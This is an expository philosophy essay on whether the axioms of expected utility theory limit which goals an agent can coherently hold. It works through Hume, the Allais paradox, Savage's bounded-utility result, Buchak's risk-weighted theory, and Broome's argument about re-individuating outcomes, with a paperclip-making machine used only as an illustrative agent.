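# Do the Axioms of Rational Preference Restrict What an Agent Can Want?

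## Preferences, axioms and utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, where an agent does not know for sure what its options will lead to. The theory places a few conditions, called axioms, on the agent's preferences. A theorem shows that any agent whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if it had assigned a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and then taken the option with the highest expected utility. On the usual reading, the axioms govern only how an agent's preferences fit together, so an agent could pursue any final goal, even making as many paperclips as possible, without violating them. Some philosophers think this freedom leaves the axioms empty. Others think that a person can satisfy every axiom and still want something irrational. Still others think there are limits on how strange a set of preferences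 an observer can sensibly ascribe to anyone.

The idea behind the usual reading is much older than the axioms. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume held that a man who prefers "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on his finger does nothing contrary to reason. He argued that a belief is false when it fails to match what it represents, but a passion (his word for desires and emotions alike) represents nothing, so it cannot be false or contrary to reason. His anger, he wrote, no more refers to some other object than his thirst or his being over five feet tall does. He allowed that a passion can go wrong when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not bring about the end, but he held that even then the fault lies in the judgment. For example, someone who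 longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once a friend convinces him that he is mistaken.

Hume also thought it was not contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, or to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good to one's greater. He let people want anything and, as the last example shows, set no condition on how their wants relate to each other. In *Decision Theory*, a survey for the *Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy*, Buchak notes that people often call expected utility theory "Humean", and connects the label with Hume's view that we can criticise a person's choice of means but not her ends. The label fits only partly, because the theory does restrict how preferences relate to each other. An agent may want the world destroyed and its finger unscratched, but it breaks an axiom if it prefers A to B,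 B to C and C to A.

Philosophers distinguish structural from substantive rationality. Structural rationality requires that one's attitudes fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a person who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, but does not intend to get on her bike. Her intention to shop and her belief may each be fine, but they don't fit with her lack of an intention to get on the bike. Substantive rationality requires that one's attitudes respond correctly to reasons, so it can condemn a single attitude. Someone who stakes his life savings on a horse race may have consistent attitudes, but he can still be criticized because he has strong reasons not to make the bet.

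A critic can spot a structural failure without knowing much about the person or the subject of her thoughts. The mistake would be the same if the example involved medical school and an entrance exam instead of groceries and a bike. The complaint against the gambler, however, depends entirely on what he stands to lose and what he knows about the horse. The encyclopedia's list of structural failures includes cyclical preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Philosophers disagree about whether both requirements are requirements of rationality. John Broome, among others, uses the word only for coherence, while Fogal and Worsnip (2021) defend a deep distinction between two kinds of rationality. Expected utility theory is structural by design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the field as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside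 questions about which desires are appropriate.

### The four axioms

The theory starts from outcomes, which describe what finally happens in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about. If an agent cares how it gets its money, $100 from honest work and $100 from theft are different outcomes. A lottery is a list of outcomes with nonnegative probabilities that add up to one. A sure thing is a lottery with all the probability on one outcome.

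One can also mix lotteries. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), which sets out the theory in a form a proof-checking program can read, gives an example with three outcomes. Lottery p gives them chances of 70, 30 and 0 per cent, and lottery q gives them 20, 30 and 50 per cent. Suppose a device selects p with probability 0.6 or q with probability 0.4, and the agent then plays the selected lottery. The overall chances are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the theory treats the two-stage gamble as the same as the single lottery with those chances. The mixture is written 0.6p + 0.4q.

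The agent's preferences are a ranking of lotteries. The notation p ≿ q means that the agent regards p as at least as good as q, p ≻ q means that it strictly prefers p, and p ~ q means that it is indifferent between them. Some economists take a preference to be only a disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take it to be a judgment that explains the choice.

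The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the founding version of the theory in 1944, and textbooks usually credit them with four axioms.

Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries: for all p and q, either p ≿ q or q ≿ p. Being indifferent between them satisfies this requirement, but having no view does not. Suppose someone has to rank a world in which two more people learn to read against a world in which two more people live to sixty. If she cannot say that either is better or that they are equally good, her preferences are incomplete. Many philosophers doubt that this is irrational, since rationality might govern only the judgments a person actually makes. A common weaker requirement, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that she must be able to fill the gaps without violating the other conditions.

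Transitivity requires that if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r, which rules out cycles. A car buyer can violate it without noticing if she compares each pair of cars by a different feature. She might rank car B at least as high as car A for speed, and car C at least as high as B for safety, but strictly prefer A to C for looks.

Independence requires that if p ≻ q, then αp + (1 − α)r ≻ αq + (1 − α)r for any third lottery r and any probability α above zero. The same holds for indifference. The part that two gambles share should not affect which one the agent prefers. Someone who prefers a holiday in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam should also prefer a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff to a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Independence seems obvious, but in 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais produced a case in which many people violate it. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia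 of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets at random.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| First choice, option B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, option C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Second choice, option D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose B over A because they do not want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. The same people choose C over D because they will probably get nothing either way, so they might as well try for the larger prize. But within each choice, the last column is the same for both options, and removing it makes A identical to C and B identical to D. The axiom therefore allows either preference on its own but not both together.

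*The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) reports that von Neumann and Morgenstern never explicitly stated the independence condition, despite its central role. This caused great confusion until the economist Edmond Malinvaud cleared the matter up in 1952. The condition first appeared in print in 1950, in papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash. The four axioms are therefore von Neumann and Morgenstern's only in the sense that they are the standard way of presenting the theory.

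Continuity, the most technical of the four axioms, requires that if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse. In symbols, there are probabilities α and β strictly between 0 and 1 for which αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r. This rules out outcomes so bad that any chance of them, however small, would spoil every gamble, or so good that any chance of them would redeem every gamble. When asked whether they would accept some risk of death for $10, many people will refuse at any odds. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a very small chance of death.

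### From preferences to numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects these conditions with numbers. Given a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a number u(x) to each outcome x, such that for all lotteries p and q

p ≿ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

The sum on each side is the lottery's expected utility, found by multiplying the number for each outcome by its probability and adding the results. The function u is called a utility representation of the preferences. The Allais preferences have no utility representation, because u would have to make 0.34u($2,400) greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0) to rank B above A, and smaller to rank C above D.

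We can construct an agent's utilities from its preferences. Suppose an agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign 0 to the worst outcome, Amsterdam, and 1 to the best, Cardiff. To find the number for Bangkok, we offer the agent a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until it is indifferent. If it is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. The same procedure works with more outcomes, because continuity guarantees a point of indifference for each one. By independence, the agent is indifferent between any lottery and the one we get by replacing each outcome with a best-or-worst gamble that the agent likes as much as that outcome. The new lottery reduces to a single gamble between the best outcome and the worst, in which the chance of the best is Σ p(x)u(x). The agent prefers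 gambles with a higher chance of the best outcome, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Had Amsterdam received 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have received 4, three quarters of the way up the new scale. The new numbers are 4u + 1. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, then so does u′ = au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Mathematicians say that u is unique up to positive affine transformation. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they differ in their zero and in the size of their degree. Changing the scale can move the zero point, but it preserves the ratios between gaps. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. The numbers also don't allow comparisons between people, because two travellers with identical preferences over the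 three cities would get identical numbers even if one thought Cardiff wonderful and the other thought it only the least bad of the three.

Completeness and transitivity alone would yield only numbers that put outcomes in order of preference. Any numbers in the right order would do, so their averages mean nothing. For example, an even chance between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, and an even chance between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but gives the second gamble the higher average.

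In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli treated utility as a satisfaction that a rational agent tries to obtain. He proposed that money brings less satisfaction the more of it one has, and that one should maximise the expected logarithm of one's total wealth. Everyone who followed this rule had to value money in the same way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead began with an agent's preferences, whatever these might be, and constructed utility from them as a number. If a woman with coherent preferences gives her savings to famine relief, the outcome in which strangers eat and her account is empty gets a higher number than the one in which she keeps the money, because she prefers it. She is trying to feed the strangers, not to gain utility, which she may never have heard of.

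Philosophers still disagree about what the number represents. Buchak distinguishes the view that preferences define utility from the view that they merely reveal it, as a thermometer reveals heat. On the second view, strength of desire is a real quantity that exists independently of preferences. She reports that the first view is more popular today. The theorem does not assume that strengths of desire exist, because its premises concern only preferences. If they do exist, a further argument is needed to show that u measures them.

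### Savage's theory

Unlike lotteries, most choices don't come with given probabilities. A cook who has broken five eggs into a bowl, for example, may have to decide whether to add a sixth without knowing how likely it is to be rotten. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dealt with such cases by replacing lotteries with states and acts. A state is a way the world might be, such as the egg being good or rotten, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. Breaking the egg into the bowl yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. Savage proved that any agent whose preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, which include a close relative of independence, ranks acts by expected utility, with a single probability function over the states and a utility function unique up to positive affine transformation. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, calls this the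 first rigorous derivation of probabilities and utilities together from conditions on preference. Preferences can indicate probabilities because someone who would rather win a prize on heads than win the same prize on tails presumably thinks heads more likely. This inference requires that the prize be worth as much to her whichever way the coin lands, and Savage built that requirement into his axioms.

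None of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms mentions money, pain, paperclips or anything else that an agent might want. As Buchak observes, one can check whether preferences obey such axioms without looking at their content. But a condition on the pattern of preferences might still exclude a particular preference, depending on what the preferences range over and what the formal set-up assumes. Is there any pair of different outcomes, x and y, for which the axioms alone rule out preferring x to y, whatever else the agent prefers?

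## The neutral view: any goal can be held coherently

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms don't rule out any such pair. We can show this by taking one coherent agent and swapping the outcomes in its preferences to make other coherent agents.

Suppose an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms, and it prefers outcome a to outcome b. A list assigns each outcome a replacement, with no replacement used twice. It replaces a with x and b with y, and can shuffle the remaining outcomes in any way. Each lottery p then becomes a lottery p* that gives each replacement the probability p gave the original. Now suppose a second agent ranks p* against q* exactly as the first ranks p against q.

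The second agent's preferences are complete, because every lottery is the swapped version of some lottery, and the first agent can compare the originals. They are transitive, since any cycle among the swapped lotteries would match a cycle among the originals. For independence, we need to notice that mixing two lotteries and then swapping gives the same result as swapping first and then mixing:

(αp + (1 − α)r)* = αp* + (1 − α)r*.

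So if the second agent broke independence with p*, q* and r*, the first agent would have broken it with p, q and r. Continuity also holds, with the same α and β. The second agent is therefore coherent, and it prefers x to y because the first agent prefers a to b. Since this works for any x and y, some coherent agent prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, and another has the opposite preference.

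The theorem also proves a stronger result more directly. Whatever numbers we assign to the outcomes, ranking lotteries by their expected number satisfies all four axioms. A coherent agent could therefore rank a finite set of outcomes from best to worst in any order, however odd. But the swapping argument applies more widely, because it doesn't depend on expected utility. It works for any condition that mentions only outcomes in general, probabilities and the preference relation, and for Savage's axioms if we swap the outcomes and leave the states alone.

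### Paperclips and lives

Suppose a machine controls a factory and wants as many paperclips as possible. The factory will produce a million paperclips, 400,000 or none. As with the three cities, we give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the machine ranks its options by the expected number of paperclips, it is indifferent between 400,000 for certain and a 40 per cent chance of a million, so 400,000 paperclips have a utility of 0.4.

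The machine can now choose between two production plans. Plan S relies on an untested process that will either work perfectly or fail completely, with equal probability. Plan T is more cautious.

| Utility | Paperclip machine | Relief agency | Chance under S | Chance under T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 paperclips | 1,000,000 people survive | 50% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 400,000 paperclips | 400,000 people survive | 0% | 70% |
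| 0 | No paperclips | Nobody survives | 50% | 10% |

The expected utility of S is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5. The expected utility of T is (0.2 × 1) + (0.7 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.48. The machine therefore chooses S.

The third column replaces the paperclips with people whom a relief agency might save from a famine. If the agency is indifferent at the same odds, it has the same utilities, so its plans have expected utilities of 0.5 and 0.48 and it chooses S. If we instead write "nobody survives" in the top row and "1,000,000 people survive" in the bottom one, the agent wants the people to die, but the expected utilities are still 0.5 and 0.48. Someone who saw only the numbers could not tell which of the three agents they described.

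Buchak compares the axioms with those of logic, which let us tell whether a set of beliefs is consistent without asking what the beliefs are about. "All the paperclips are red, and this one isn't" is inconsistent, and remains so if we replace the paperclips with roses. Johanna Thoma (2019), in *Decision Theory*, adds that anyone who thinks some ends are irrational in themselves should regard the theory as incomplete at best, since it rules out only combinations of preferences.

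The swapping argument needs the outcomes to be separate, complete descriptions of what happens. In Jeffrey's version of the theory, preferences range over propositions, so an agent can rank "I go to Cardiff or Bangkok" as well as "I go to Cardiff" and "I go to Bangkok". Thoma explains that the value of an "or" proposition depends on the values of its parts. It is their average, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each part is, so no coherent agent ranks the "or" proposition above both parts. Swapping "Cardiff or Bangkok" with "Amsterdam" and leaving everything else in place could easily produce such a ranking. A legitimate swap has to preserve the logical relations, so replacing Cardiff with Amsterdam must also turn "Cardiff or Bangkok" into "Amsterdam or Bangkok". The averaging rule restricts how an agent can rank logically related propositions, but any destination can still be the favourite.

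### Dreier's reading of the theory

The phrase "maximise expected utility" makes the theory sound less neutral than it is, because it suggests that everyone wants the same thing. *Rational preference* (James Dreier, 1996) asks what "utility" could mean if decision theory is to serve as a theory of practical rationality. Thoma lists Dreier among the defenders of constructivism, the view that a utility function is just a convenient way to represent preferences that satisfy the axioms. On this view, an agent who wants to be rational should attend to the axioms instead of utility, because "maximise your utility" adds no further advice.

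Buchak distinguishes two readings of the instruction to maximise expected utility. The first, "Given your utility function, maximize its expectation", assumes that the agent already has a utility function. Only the second, "Be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximize", is equivalent to obeying the axioms. No utility function represents the Allais preferences, so a constructivist can't accuse someone who has them of failing to maximise her utility function. The constructivist can say only that her two preferences are inconsistent with each other, and she could fix this by changing either one.

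This suits Humeans well. Hume thought that reason could not condemn a passion, and a theory that prescribed what to maximise would come close to condemning one. The axioms allow a Humean to criticise a set of preferences without criticising any preference in it. Dreier, who found Humeanism strongly attractive, hoped for this result. He thought that if Humeans are right about practical rationality, decision theory must play a very large part in their account.

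The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a puzzle about the common claim that having consistent preferences is the same as taking the means to one's ends. There are many ways to be consistent, and surely not all of them serve one's true ends. Suppose a man cares most about his children, but his preferences, though coherent, always favour his career. Someone who believes that strengths of desire exist independently of preferences can say that the man is failing to pursue what he most wants. A constructivist has to reply either that his preferences determine what he most wants, or that the failure, if there is one, lies outside decision theory. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, goes further and asks what authority preferences have over what we should do, given that we can sometimes resist them. He concludes that rational choices maximise expected goodness rather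 than a measure of preference.

### Absolute priority

The swapping argument also applies to preferences that break an axiom. Swapping the outcomes produces preferences that break it too, so whatever the axioms exclude for paperclips they also exclude for lives. But goals often concern amounts, priorities or risks, and an axiom that treats every good alike may still exclude some of these goals.

An agent might put saving a life ahead of any number of paperclips, ranking lotteries by the expected number of lives saved and using the expected number of paperclips only to break ties. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because a dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter and then, among words that share it, by the second. The agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence.

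Suppose an agent wants paperclips but won't accept even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a life to make one. Its preferences violate continuity. Let x be saving a life and making one paperclip, y be saving the life and making no paperclip, and z be doing neither. The agent prefers x to y and y to z, so continuity requires that some gamble between x and z be better than y. But every such gamble carries some chance of losing the life, so the agent prefers y to all of them. No utility function can represent these preferences. As the chance of x approaches certainty, the expected utility of the gamble approaches u(x). If y is at least as good as every one of these gambles, then u(y) must be at least u(x), which contradicts the agent's preference for x over y.

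A coherent agent can behave very much like the lexical agent. Suppose the factory can make at most 999,999 paperclips, and the coherent agent values a paperclip at 1 and a life at 1,000,000. When outcomes are certain, both agents always choose the one with more lives. They differ only when outcomes are uncertain. The coherent agent will accept an extra one-in-two-million chance of losing a life to gain one paperclip, because the risk lowers expected value by half a unit and the paperclip raises it by one.

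Continuity therefore allows an agent to value lives, paperclips or both, at any finite rate of exchange. An agent violates it by giving either one absolute priority over the other, so the axiom limits the form of the agent's preferences rather than their object. Still, someone who refuses on principle to trade a life for money at any odds may feel that the absoluteness is exactly what she cares about, and continuity rules that out. She could give up continuity and keep the other three axioms, but she would then need an ordered list of utilities, one for each level of priority, instead of a single number.

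### Unlimited paperclips

More surprisingly, Savage's axioms also exclude value that grows in proportion to the number of paperclips without limit. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves that if preferences satisfy all seven axioms, then utility is bounded, meaning that it never rises above one fixed number or falls below another, however good or bad the outcome. Savage did not realise this when he published the theory in 1954. Fishburn reports that he and Savage discovered it some years later, and describes the proof as essentially Savage's.

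The proof depends on the seventh axiom. Roughly, it requires an agent that prefers an act f to every outcome another act g could yield to regard f as at least as good as g. Suppose a machine values every extra paperclip as much as the last, and we toss a fair coin until it lands heads. Act f yields 2 paperclips if heads first comes up on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. This is the St Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century. Each possible length of the game adds one paperclip to the expected number, since half of 2 is 1, a quarter of 4 is 1, and so on. Even if we stopped the game after a thousand tosses, it would be worth a thousand paperclips. The machine therefore prefers the full game to any fixed number of paperclips.

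Act g is the same game except that it yields 3 paperclips instead of 2 when the first toss lands heads. The machine also prefers g to any fixed number of paperclips. Each outcome of g is a fixed number of paperclips, so the machine prefers f to every outcome of g, and by the seventh axiom f is at least as good as g. Likewise, the machine prefers g to every outcome of f, so g is at least as good as f. The machine must therefore be indifferent between them. But g yields more than f half the time and the same amount otherwise, so Savage's other axioms require the machine to prefer g, which contradicts its indifference.

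Changing the utility curve doesn't help unless the new curve has an upper limit, because the proof requires only outcomes with ever higher utilities. Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm gives the original game a finite value, but it still grows without limit, so larger prizes bring the problem back.

A paperclip maximiser can still satisfy Savage's axioms. It might give n paperclips a utility of n/(n + 1,000,000), which rises with every paperclip but never reaches 1. It would then always prefer more paperclips to fewer, but it would gamble differently from the proportional machine. A million paperclips have a utility of one half, so it would refuse to swap a certain million for a coin toss that gives none on tails, however many it gives on heads. The proportional machine would accept the toss if heads gave more than two million.

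Many people think that saving a person matters just as much when a billion others are already safe as when nobody is. A bound on utility rules out this view for unlimited numbers of people, so it restricts what an agent can value, even though it applies to every good in the same way.

Savage's first six axioms yield expected utility for acts with finitely many possible outcomes, and Fishburn needs the seventh to prove that utility is bounded. Unbounded utility conflicts with the axioms because Savage also requires the agent to rank every act, including games that could go on for ever. Other theories require less. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gives axioms that cover some gambles with infinitely many outcomes without forcing utility to be bounded. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (1986) removes the bound by no longer requiring the agent to rank every pair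 of acts. A forum post called *Utility need not be bounded* defends a similar idea by comparing gambles to functions. Mathematicians accept that some functions have no integral, and the post argues that some gambles may likewise have no expected utility.

Wedgwood distinguishes coherence axioms, such as transitivity, from structure axioms, which require the agent to have a complete set of preferences over a sufficiently rich range of options. An agent can maximise expected utility without satisfying the structure axioms, although we need them to prove that it does so. This helps people who think that utility measures a real strength of preference to explain the bound as a side effect of the mathematics rather than a requirement of rationality. It helps Dreier's kind of Humean much less, because if having a utility function consists in satisfying the axioms, then, as Wedgwood observes, a rational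 agent has to satisfy all of them, including the structure axioms. A constructivist who wants to allow proportional value without limit must therefore choose different axioms from Savage's.

### Caring about risk

Independence rules out caring about how a gamble's outcomes are spread as a whole. It therefore rules out the common Allais choices of B ($2,400 for certain) over A, and C (a 33 per cent chance of $2,500) over D (a 34 per cent chance of $2,400). People who choose this way may have ordinary feelings about money and simply give extra weight to the worst possible outcome.

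Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that such people can be perfectly rational. In her theory, we value a gamble by starting with the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to do at least as well as, and adding each possible improvement multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that much. In option A, the worst outcome is nothing, there is a 99 per cent chance of gaining at least $2,400, and there is a 33 per cent chance of gaining a further $100. If the weights equal the chances, and utility equals dollars, A is worth (0.99 × 2,400) + (0.33 × 100) = 2,409, which is its expected value. But a cautious agent might give a 99 per cent chance a weight of only 0.97, a 34 per cent chance a weight of 0.31 and a 33 per cent chance a weight of 0.30.

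| Option | Expected value | Value with the cautious weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,409 | 2,358 |
| B | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| C | 825 | 750 |
| D | 816 | 744 |

The cautious agent chooses B and C, as many people do. Her utilities are ordinary, since each additional dollar adds the same amount.

Buchak's defence starts from the idea that rationality means taking the means to one's ends. An agent who knows what each act will lead to should simply choose the act that leads to the outcome she wants most. Buchak points out that when the agent doesn't know, it is a real philosophical question what taking the means to her ends requires. According to expected utility theory, she should choose the act that does best on average. But someone who will face a choice only once may reasonably care about the worst case as well as the average. On Buchak's view, it is up to the agent how to trade a better guaranteed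 minimum against a chance of something better, just as her utilities are up to her.

Her opponents reply that such an agent will harm her own interests. Buchak's survey of decision theory mentions an argument by Peter Wakker that people who violate one of the axioms will sometimes avoid free information. For example, suppose that before the cautious agent chooses between C and D, someone offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is one of the 34 that could pay her anything. If it isn't, her choice makes no difference. If it is, C becomes a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500 and D becomes $2,400 for certain. If she gives that chance a weight of 0.95, C is now worth only 2,375 to her, so she will switch to D. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to choosing D, which she values at 744, over C, which she values at 750, so she will decline it if she foresees this.

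Refusing free information looks like a defect, though a defender of risk-weighting can answer that the information is not free if it will lead the agent to choose what she now regards as the worse plan. Either way, independence restricts her attitude to gambles, not which outcomes she can want. She would still violate it if the dollars were replaced with paperclips or lives, while another agent with the opposite tastes in outcomes and no special concern for risk would satisfy it.

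This makes the theory less permissive than the slogan "any goal can be held coherently" suggests. An agent can want anything that she can include in the description of an outcome, but she cannot want a gamble to distribute probability across outcomes in a particular way. She might try to get round this by including that concern in the outcomes themselves, so that winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed $2,400 counts as a worse outcome than winning nothing without having had that option.

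## The objection that neutrality makes the axioms empty

Redescribing the outcomes in this way makes the Allais preferences consistent with the axioms. Winning nothing under option A is now a different outcome from winning nothing under option C, so removing the last column no longer makes A identical to C, and independence no longer rules out choosing both B and C. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we could do the same with any violation of expected utility theory. If outcomes include everything an agent cares about, and an agent can care about anything, the axioms may not forbid any choices.

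Broome turned this worry into an argument against the neutral view in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and developed it in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). The essay distinguishes two kinds of Humean, both of whom believe that no preference is irrational on its own. An extreme Humean accepts no further restriction, while a moderate Humean adds that a person cannot rationally have certain preferences together.

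Moderate Humeans accept two kinds of constraint on preferences. One concerns means and ends. If you prefer the outcome of act A to that of act B, and you have no preference between the acts themselves, it is irrational to prefer B. The other is consistency, which the axioms of decision theory are supposed to capture. Someone who thinks an agent can want anything, so long as its preferences obey the axioms, is therefore a moderate Humean. Broome argues that this position is unstable, using transitivity, an axiom few people dispute.

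### Maurice and the polite guest

Broome's example is a man called Maurice. Given a choice between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays at home, because cities bore him. Given a choice between Rome and mountaineering, he goes to Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. But given a choice between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. (Choosing Rome over the mountains does not strike him as cowardly, since he thinks of it as cultured.) His preferences form a cycle:

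home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home.

Maurice breaks transitivity, yet his explanation makes sense. He doesn't mind being at home. He minds being at home when he could have been up a mountain. We can include this in the outcomes by splitting "home" in two, which gives

home, having turned down Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having turned down mountaineering.

There are now four outcomes in a straight line, and the cycle has gone. Philosophers call this move re-individuation.

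*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) retells a more everyday example from the economist Amartya Sen. A host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Offered the two apples, he politely takes the small one. His choices form a cycle too, but it would be odd to call him irrational for being polite. We can remove the cycle by distinguishing "a big apple, leaving the host an orange" from "a big apple, leaving the host a small one".

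In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) observes that a reasonable-looking cycle can arise whenever someone cares about two or more features of the outcomes and one of those features matters only in some comparisons. Cowardice, for example, matters to Maurice only when he compares home with mountaineering.

### Removing any cycle

Nothing in the method depends on cowardice or manners. Suppose all we know about an agent is that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. We can split A according to what the agent could have had instead:

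A when the alternative is B ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A when the alternative is C.

This order is transitive whatever A, B and C are. A longer cycle also needs only one split, at the outcome where it begins and ends.

If the agent's preferences contain many overlapping cycles, we can split each outcome into several, one for each alternative it could be paired with. "A when the alternative is B" can then be paired only with "B when the alternative is A", so each new outcome appears in exactly one possible choice. Transitivity restricts preferences only when two of them share an outcome, as when someone prefers p to q and q to r. Since no two choices now share an outcome, no set of choices between pairs can violate transitivity.

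Broome's conclusion concerns practical preferences, which are preferences between outcomes that a person could have to choose between. A transitive order also commits Maurice to some comparisons between outcomes that he could never have to choose between. For example, he has to rank "home, having turned down Rome" above mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, because if he stayed home when mountaineering was on offer, he would be turning down mountaineering instead of Rome. James Dreier builds a Humean reply on such comparisons, but they don't limit the choices Maurice can make.

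If people can split outcomes however they like, transitivity is an empty requirement, because any preferences can satisfy it. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem, and Broome asks of the splitting, "Where will it all end?" Defenders of the neutral view can't simply accuse Broome of abusing the theory, because they also need detailed outcomes to distinguish honest earnings from stolen ones. Savage too required descriptions that leave out nothing relevant to the agent.

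### Herb's shares

Filipović's example of an investor called Herb makes it harder to conclude from this that people are simply more rational than they look. Herb can buy shares in Fiat, Renault or Volkswagen, and his only objective is a high return. But he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault. Between Fiat and Renault, he feels that Fiat is a good buy. He therefore prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat.

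Splitting "Fiat" gives

Fiat when the alternative is Renault ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen.

Herb's preference order has the same form as Maurice's, so if transitivity permits Maurice's, it also permits Herb's. Yet a Fiat share pays the same dividend whichever other share Herb could have bought, and his preferences seem cyclic.

The constraint on means applies only to someone who has no preference between the acts themselves. Herb has one, because he hates buying Fiat when he could have bought Volkswagen, so a moderate Humean cannot use the constraint to criticise him for choosing bad means to his only end, a high return. We could defend anyone who chooses poor means in the same way, by crediting him with a dislike of the better ones, and the constraint would then be as empty as transitivity.

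Banning descriptions that merely name the rejected alternative doesn't help much either. Filipović imagines that Herb instead expects Italian car shares to do worse than German ones because of Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War. A Humean can blame Herb's silly belief about share prices without criticizing his preferences, so the example needs a small change. Suppose Herb has no such belief, but because of the war he just dislikes owning part of Italian industry when he could have owned part of German industry. His reason is now about history and nationality, but it still applies only when he compares Fiat with Volkswagen.

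This would not trouble an economist who uses expected utility theory only to describe what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theorists embrace the result and treat the theory as a way of organising an agent's beliefs and desires rather than as a standard the agent could fail to meet. Moderate Humeans can't embrace it so easily, because they think that practical rationality consists in coherence. On their view, if no choices are incoherent, no choices are irrational.

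We could also refuse to split outcomes by their alternatives. Staying home would then be the same outcome whatever Maurice had turned down, and both he and the polite guest would violate transitivity. Filipović prefers this solution and concludes that transitivity is not a universal requirement of rationality. Maurice could take the first option he finds acceptable, in which case he would never cycle through his options. Refusing to split outcomes gives the axiom some content again, but it means admitting that some rational people violate it. Broome wants to keep transitivity as a requirement for everyone, so he needs a rule that allows some splits and forbids others.

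### Broome's two remedies

Maurice's defence is that the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes and that he is entitled to prefer one to the other. Broome offers a remedy that limits each claim.

The principle of individuation limits when outcomes count as distinct. Two outcomes are distinct if and only if some difference between them would make it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome calls such a difference a justifier. If turning down mountaineering makes no such difference to staying home, then "home" is a single outcome and the original cycle returns.

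The requirement of indifference limits the second claim. We may divide outcomes as finely as we like, but a person must be indifferent between two of them if and only if they do not differ in a justifier. Suppose again that turning down mountaineering is not a justifier. Maurice prefers "home, having turned down Rome" to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so by transitivity he must prefer "home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering. He must also be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, so he must prefer "home, having turned down mountaineering" to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering, so he violates transitivity even when we distinguish four outcomes.

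Broome regards the remedies as essentially the same condition. Where there is no justifier, we can say either that there is a single outcome, which nobody can prefer to itself, or that there are two outcomes that a rational person must rank equally. (Johan Gustafsson later used the principle of individuation in his money-pump arguments.)

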